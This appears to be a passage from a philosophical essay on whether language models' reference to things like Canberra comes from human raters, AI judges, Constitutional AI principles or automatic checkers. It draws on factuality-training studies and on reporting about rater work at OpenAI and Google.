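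Later work has kept the automatic judges. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of one for any answer in which a larger model found no conflict with retrieved web pages, including "I don't know", and zero otherwise. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When the model had to answer a set of short questions without the option of declining, it was right 20.2 per cent of the time before training and 20.6 per cent after. Training had taught it when to withhold claims, with little change in how much it knew.

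In the same study, a language model that scored answers for general quality was poor at judging whether they were true. Using its scores as the reward in training slightly increased the share of false claims. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one answer, the answer's score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness in people's overall scores.

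The table gives the share of correct claims in biographies. The studies covered different people and used different checkers, so only the before and after figures within the same row can be compared.

| Model and study | What supplied the preferences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Tian and colleagues | Wikipedia, through a checking model | 70.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, Tian and colleagues | Agreement among a model's own answers | 70.1% | 84.6% |
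| Llama 2 7B, Lin, Gao and colleagues | A checker's ranking of answers from memory | 37.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, Lin, Gao and colleagues | Preference for document-aided answers | 35.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues | Web pages, through a checking model | 23.8% | 54.2% |

None of these preferences came from people, so none of the experiments tests whether a model inherits anything from raters. Other recent methods have the same limitation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses an automatic reward and describes human verification as expensive and slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties its reward to facts the base model can already express. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two earlier ones that both rely on automatic checks.

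The closest comparison with human feedback is the chat version of Llama 2, which scored 74.8 per cent on Tian and colleagues' biographies. Both of their automatic methods scored higher, but Meta's raters were not judging accuracy alone, so the gap is weak evidence of what careful raters could achieve. In the other experiments, human knowledge still reached the model through the Wikipedia articles and web pages people had written, but a program did the rating.

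### Colours and directions

Two studies suggest that language models can learn something about space without human feedback, even though words for directions and colours might seem especially hard to learn from text and so a good place for raters to contribute. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave text-only models examples from small worlds written out as text, such as a grid that showed what "left" meant, then asked about related words that the examples had not covered, such as "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest, GPT-3, could extend the mapping to some of the new words. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of Llama 2 base models with a simple linear formula.

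Søgaard also points to translation, where models of different languages arrange their words in such similar patterns that software can match many words between them without a dictionary. He takes this as support for what he calls weak referential semantics, in which a model's states line up with some other representation of the world. He claims less support for strong referential semantics, in which those states would connect to the world itself.

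Suppose a model has learned from text that north is opposite south and east is opposite west, and nothing else about directions. These four words can be placed on a real compass in eight ways that keep both pairs opposite, and what the model has learned fits all eight. Choosing the right one takes three bits, so three well-chosen comparisons could be enough if the rater could see which real direction the model assigned to each word. A rater who saw only sentences could not help, because "north is opposite south" is true in every arrangement.

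Raters could therefore add a great deal with a few choices if the model's internal pattern left the referents open and the raters judged outputs connected to something other than text. The settlers who rated weather forecasts on Mars met the second condition. A chain theorist will deny that ordinary chatbots meet the first, because people on Earth had already fixed what "north" refers to when they wrote the corpus.

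### Results that would count against each theory

Comparing models' parameters cannot refute a theory on which reference depends on history, because identical models can have different histories. Rhee accepts that features for particular entities are only indirect evidence of the derivative reference he thinks models may have. Experiments can still test the further claims each theory makes about training.

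| Theory | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of communication | Feedback leaves the use of familiar names much as it was | Tuned models that regularly use familiar names for different things |
| Selection by raters | Preferences for truth give more influence to states that carry facts | Accuracy rises, but only states for tone or caution gain influence |
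| Internal organisation | Base and tuned models with similar patterns refer alike | Patterns that match colours or places appear only after feedback |
| Feedback as the only source of reference | Feedback supplies links to the world that base models lack | Base models already use states that track the world when they answer |

The results so far fit the first and third rows. Du and colleagues' transplants suggest that a state for a city keeps its role after tuning, and the studies of colours and places found patterns in models that had received no feedback. These results also make the view in the last row harder to defend, although its defenders can reply that a base model's states have the wrong history to count as reference.

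The question in the second row remains open. Tian and colleagues measured accuracy but not which internal states gained influence, while Du and colleagues examined internal states but did not isolate preferences for truth. Chen and colleagues' result gives some reason for doubt, because a model that learns to leave out uncertain claims may be relying on a state that tracks its own confidence rather than the facts. A direct test would train one copy of a model on choices by raters who know a subject and another on choices by raters who do not, and measure the internal states of both before and after training. Researchers could also have raters reward one consistent use of an invented word and test whether the model extends that use to new questions.

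Grindrod called training on human feedback a "relatively marginal procedure". Lin, Ravichander and colleagues use "marginal" differently, for tokens that the base model ranked second or third, so their count of such tokens does not test his claim. If he meant that feedback contributes little of a model's knowledge, these results support him, because tuning left the location of facts almost unchanged and most of the tokens in a tuned model's answers were ones the base model ranked first.

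Training on preferences can have large effects. In a study by Tian and colleagues, less than a kilobyte of preferences cut false claims in model-written biographies by about 60 per cent, and tuning raised Llama 3.1's refusals of harmful requests from 21 to 98 per cent. But neither effect required people to compare answers. An automatic checker supplied the preferences in the first case, and a version of Llama 3.1 trained only on example answers refused 99 per cent of the same requests.

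## Who or what now gives the feedback

The rater in the Canberra example knows or finds out which city is the capital, then chooses the answer that names it. Some raters work this way, but others judge only tone, have too little time to check facts, or ask a chatbot to choose for them. Developers also use models and programs as judges instead of raters. Records from 2025 and 2026 partly show how common practice differs from the example.

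### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Some of its projects now include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Google hires raters through other firms, including GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the reporter Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Most of the firm's first hires for this work were teachers. Others were writers, and a few had doctorates in subjects such as physics.

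Developers also pay for expertise. Mercor, which recruits raters for AI developers, told CBS News that its jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). One listing offered psychiatrists up to $350 an hour to write clinical scenarios and compare a model's answers with evidence-based standards. Feedback of this kind is close to what the inheritance reply requires, because a psychiatrist's verdict on an answer about depression can depend on patients she has treated, some of whom nobody has written about.

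Ordinary users can act as raters too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) is about models that learn from users' choices between two answers shown side by side. Users know things that no hired rater can. For example, the woman who asked about her dog Biscuit can tell whether an answer has confused him with a cat. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a user who asks for the capital of Australia is badly placed to choose between Canberra and Sydney. Users' choices are therefore better evidence of what they wanted than of the facts they lacked.

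### What raters have to judge

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, a reviewer reads the request, sums up in one sentence what the user wanted, and compares four answers. She has to note at least three points that match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI expects. She also scores each answer from 1 to 7 and justifies her choice in writing. If OpenAI trained a model on these comments, the model would receive her reasons as text, which a comparison alone can't provide.

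Much of the expected behaviour concerns style and tone. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reviewers judge whether an answer addresses the question and whether it uses too many emojis, flatters the user or sounds patronising. They do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, although Punto Informatico says they pay particular attention to medical, legal and financial answers without sources. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts. On the selection theory, ratings of tone do not give any of the model's states a function that concerns Canberra.

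One of the project's rules does bear on reference. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". In the corpus, "I" refers to whoever wrote the sentence, and some of those writers were chefs. OpenAI's rule makes sense only if "I" in ChatGPT's answers refers to the assistant, which is not a chef. Reviewers help to establish that use by enforcing the rule, but OpenAI chose it.

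Google's raters did have to check facts. One GlobalLogic worker told Bansal that she received a request with two answers, chose the one that fitted the guidelines better, and rated whether the claims were true and the sources accurate. Another said that her time for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one biography. At that speed, checking two answers would take 18 minutes, so a rater with 15 would have to leave some claims unchecked or rely on memory.

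Raters may lack expertise as well as time. According to Android Authority, Google's contractors used to skip tasks that required knowledge they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A GlobalLogic rater said he had recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, about which he had "no knowledge". Such a rater has contact with the facts only if he looks them up, and he may not know enough to recognise a good source.

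When GlobalLogic's raters disagreed, they met to settle on a score. One of them said the more domineering rater would make the other give way. The record would then contain two matching judgements that reflected only one rater's view of the answer.

It is also unclear what Google does with the results. The company told the Guardian that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". But a recruiter's undated advertisement, *AI Evaluators for Gemini (US only)*, describes tasks "used to train and evaluate" Google's model. Even if Google uses ratings only for measurement, they could affect which version it releases. Such a choice among whole models would carry very little information. For example, choosing one version out of eight takes three bits.

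### Whose judgement a rating expresses

Even a careful rater may not be giving her own opinion. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the role he calls extension, they apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the role of evidence, they give the designers independent grounds for beliefs about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the role of authority, their choices count because of who they are, usually a representative sample of the public, and not because they are likely to be correct.

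Coyne classifies OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension. The OpenAI researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also preferred contractors who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time on a test. Coyne classifies a 2022 project at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as evidence. The Anthropic researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

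If raters extend the designers' judgement, they have to set aside their own sense of a word such as "sycophantic" and apply the designers'. The designers' use then sets the standard, as the doctors' use of "arthritis" does for the patient in Burge's example. Project Lily seems to work like this. The model would inherit OpenAI's use of the word, and the reviewers would only pass it on.

"Canberra" is different, because designers have no special use of the name to pass on. Coyne observes that designers may prefer that raters follow an objective standard, and says they should then choose raters for their ability to track it. Designers who want true answers about capitals therefore want raters to go by the facts about the city, and the name has the same referent for raters and designers as it has in the corpus.

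The inheritance reply fits raters who give evidence about the facts, since their choices matter only because they tend to match the facts. Raters who give evidence about a community's attitudes are a sample of its members. Someone who judges whether a phrase is offensive helps to record what people around her find offensive, and only those attitudes settle the question. This kind of feedback comes closest to the community view of meaning, on which common practice determines what a word applies to.

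Raters with authority could settle some questions that facts and common practice leave open. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A representative group might decide how widely a model should apply "harmful" in difficult cases, although he requires the decision to be a reasonable view of harm. The group's vote could not change a fact, such as which city is the capital of Australia. Coyne's own example is who won the 2020 American presidential election. He accepts that this question has a factual answer, but gives the public authority over whether a chatbot should answer it.

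Coyne thinks different questions need different kinds of rater, and he recommends the evidence role for factual accuracy. He also warns that vague instructions leave raters to guess. When OpenAI's contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", he says, they could not tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community. If different raters guessed differently, the reward model would mix several standards for "harmless", and there might be no definite answer to whose use of the word it had learned. This problem does not arise for a word like "Canberra", which all the raters use in the same way.

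### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also let a machine judge for her. All three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI's projects said OpenAI forbids reviewers to use AI in their work. One document even bans grammar software and automatic translation. Two contractors said employers had dismissed people for breaking the rule, and one admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The suppliers of raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, also took measures to stop the raters using language models.

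How often raters do this is hard to measure, because those who do have a reason to hide it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid tasks, said that they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The figure may be too high for raters who only compare two answers, because people are more tempted to use a chatbot when they have to write than when they have to click a button. It may also be too low, because some participants may not have admitted using one.

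Suppose a rater pastes both answers about Australia into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends. The developer records her click just as if she had judged the answers herself, but what she knows about Canberra has no effect on the choice. The facts reach the record through the people who wrote the chatbot's training text, and perhaps through earlier raters who helped train it. If she used the chatbot only to translate the question, the choice would still be her own. If she read its explanation and checked the capital on an official website, she would be using the chatbot as a source, as she might use a knowledgeable friend.

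Raters who copy the same chatbot also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that raters err 16 per cent of the time on their own, and that 34 per cent of them copy one chatbot, a figure borrowed from the Prolific study for illustration. On a question that the chatbot gets wrong, about 45 per cent of choices will be wrong, and the right answer's lead in reward will fall from 1.65 to about 0.22. If slightly more than 40 per cent of raters copied the chatbot, the wrong answer would get the higher reward.

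A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Someone who picks "Sydney" because she knows it is false understands the question, and her choice depends on the facts as reliably as an honest rater's. She has all the contact with the world that the inheritance reply requires, but she does not aim to reward truth. So contact is not enough without some control over how raters use it.

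### AI judges and written principles

Developers can also deliberately remove the rater and have a language model compare the answers. Coyne calls this a major new trend, though he still describes human feedback as the dominant method. He reports early studies in which AI feedback did as well as or better than human feedback on standard tests, at a much lower cost. His descriptions don't include the share of feedback that comes from humans or models, and the number of contractors on OpenAI's projects does not show what share of its feedback they supply.

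In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a model applies them. The model receives a request, two answers and a principle, and indicates which answer fits the principle better. Its choices then train a reward model, as raters' choices would. In the original work, models judged harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

Suppose a model judges answers, one of its principles is to prefer the more accurate answer, and it prefers Canberra to Sydney as the capital of Australia. The person who chose that principle may never have thought about Australia. The model's information about Australia came from its training. So no person judged this answer, and the human judgements that affected it were about other things.

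Using an AI judge is less of a break with ordinary practice than it seems, because a reward model also scores many answers that no person has read. But a reward model generalises from choices people made between particular answers, while an AI judge generalises from how people use words such as "accurate" and "harmful" in text.

Coyne makes a similar point when he fits Constitutional AI into his scheme. He says that the choice of principles extends the designers' judgement, but that when the model decides a principle applies to an answer, it provides evidence from its pretraining text about what the principle's words mean. If a principle mentions harm, the designers have decided that harm matters, but the model gets most of its sense of what counts as harm from the millions of people who wrote that text.

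Two variants change who contributes the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public writes them, so the judge applies the public's views instead of the designers'. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts principles from choices people have already made. People do compare particular answers in this second variant, but their judgements affect new cases only through the written principles.

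### Programs that check answers

For some questions a program can award the reward without a language model. It might compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or run code to see whether it passes a set of tests. A program could also check the answer "Canberra" against a list of capitals. The list would connect the reward to the city through whoever compiled it, and the program could reuse that person's one judgement millions of times.

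To see how each kind of feedback depends on the world, suppose Australia moved its capital to Melbourne after a model's pretraining ended.

| What scores the answer | Last human judgement behind the score | What happens after the move |
|---|---|---|
| A rater who looks up the capital | Hers, about this answer | She prefers Melbourne once her sources report it |
| A rater who judges only tone | Hers, about the wording | Nothing changes |
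| A rater who copies a chatbot's choice | Those of the people who wrote or rated its training data | Nothing changes until the chatbot gets new information |
| An AI judge with written principles | The principle's author, on what should count, and the writers of the training text, on the facts | Nothing changes until the judge gets new information |
| A program with a stored list | The person who compiled the list | Nothing changes until somebody edits the list |

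An AI judge that searches the web could learn of the move as quickly as a rater could. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the checking model compared answers with retrieved web pages, so a change in the pages could have changed the reward. The important difference is therefore whether a judge can receive new information, and some human raters can't. A rater who has 15 minutes and trusts her memory will keep choosing Canberra until she happens to hear the news.

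Tests of computer code are different because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. People choose the tests, and a poor choice lets bad programs through, but a program that crashes does so whatever its author believed. Cojocariu objected that raters stand between a model and the world. A test that runs the model's code removes the rater from that position, so taking people out of the process can bring a model's output closer to what it is about, at least when that is a computer program. Cojocariu would probably say that the model still has nothing at stake.

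This advantage is limited to subjects that a program can test directly, such as code, formal proofs and board game positions. A program cannot directly test whether a sentence about the Committee of Public Safety is true. It can only compare the sentence with what people have written about the Committee.

### Judged by a model that learned from text

The inheritance reply depends on a person giving the feedback, and there is no such person when a language model judges the answers using only its training. Both the judge and the model being trained learned about cities from text. If the judge is an earlier copy of that model, its verdicts can't contain any fact about Australia that the copy didn't already have. It would be reasonable to conclude that this feedback is only another way for text to affect the model.

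This is right about where the facts come from, but judging and predicting reward different things. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing a writer's mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A judge that applies a principle of accuracy can choose Canberra even though its own corpus contained the same mistake, because it was also trained on many pages that are inconsistent with it. Feedback from a model can therefore favour states that track the facts over states that only help a model imitate writers who are wrong. On the selection theory, that could be enough to give the fact-tracking states a function, if the judge's choices follow the facts.

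The condition is hard to meet where most of the text is wrong. A judge that has learned a popular misconception will reward it, and asking that judge a thousand times won't expose the error as asking a thousand independent people might. Its standard is then closer to agreement with the corpus than to accuracy. A second model from another company may not help much if it learned from mostly the same text.

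The change from human to AI judges matters less to a chain theorist. If the model's "Canberra" refers because of how people used the name in its corpus, it did not get its reference from comparisons even when people made them, and it does not need to now. An AI judge could still affect deference. A model that accepts correction from another model is like Burge's patient asking a second patient who has read the same magazines. The second patient may be right about arthritis, but both depend on what doctors have told people.

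Human raters often depend on text as well. If a rater looks up the melting point of uranium, replacing her with a model that has read the same reference book barely changes how uranium affects the reward. Replacing the rater matters more if she is a psychiatrist who recognises that an answer would harm a patient like one she treated last month, or a user who knows that Biscuit is a dog. These facts may not be in any corpus, and in that case an AI judge could learn them only if the psychiatrist or the user told it.
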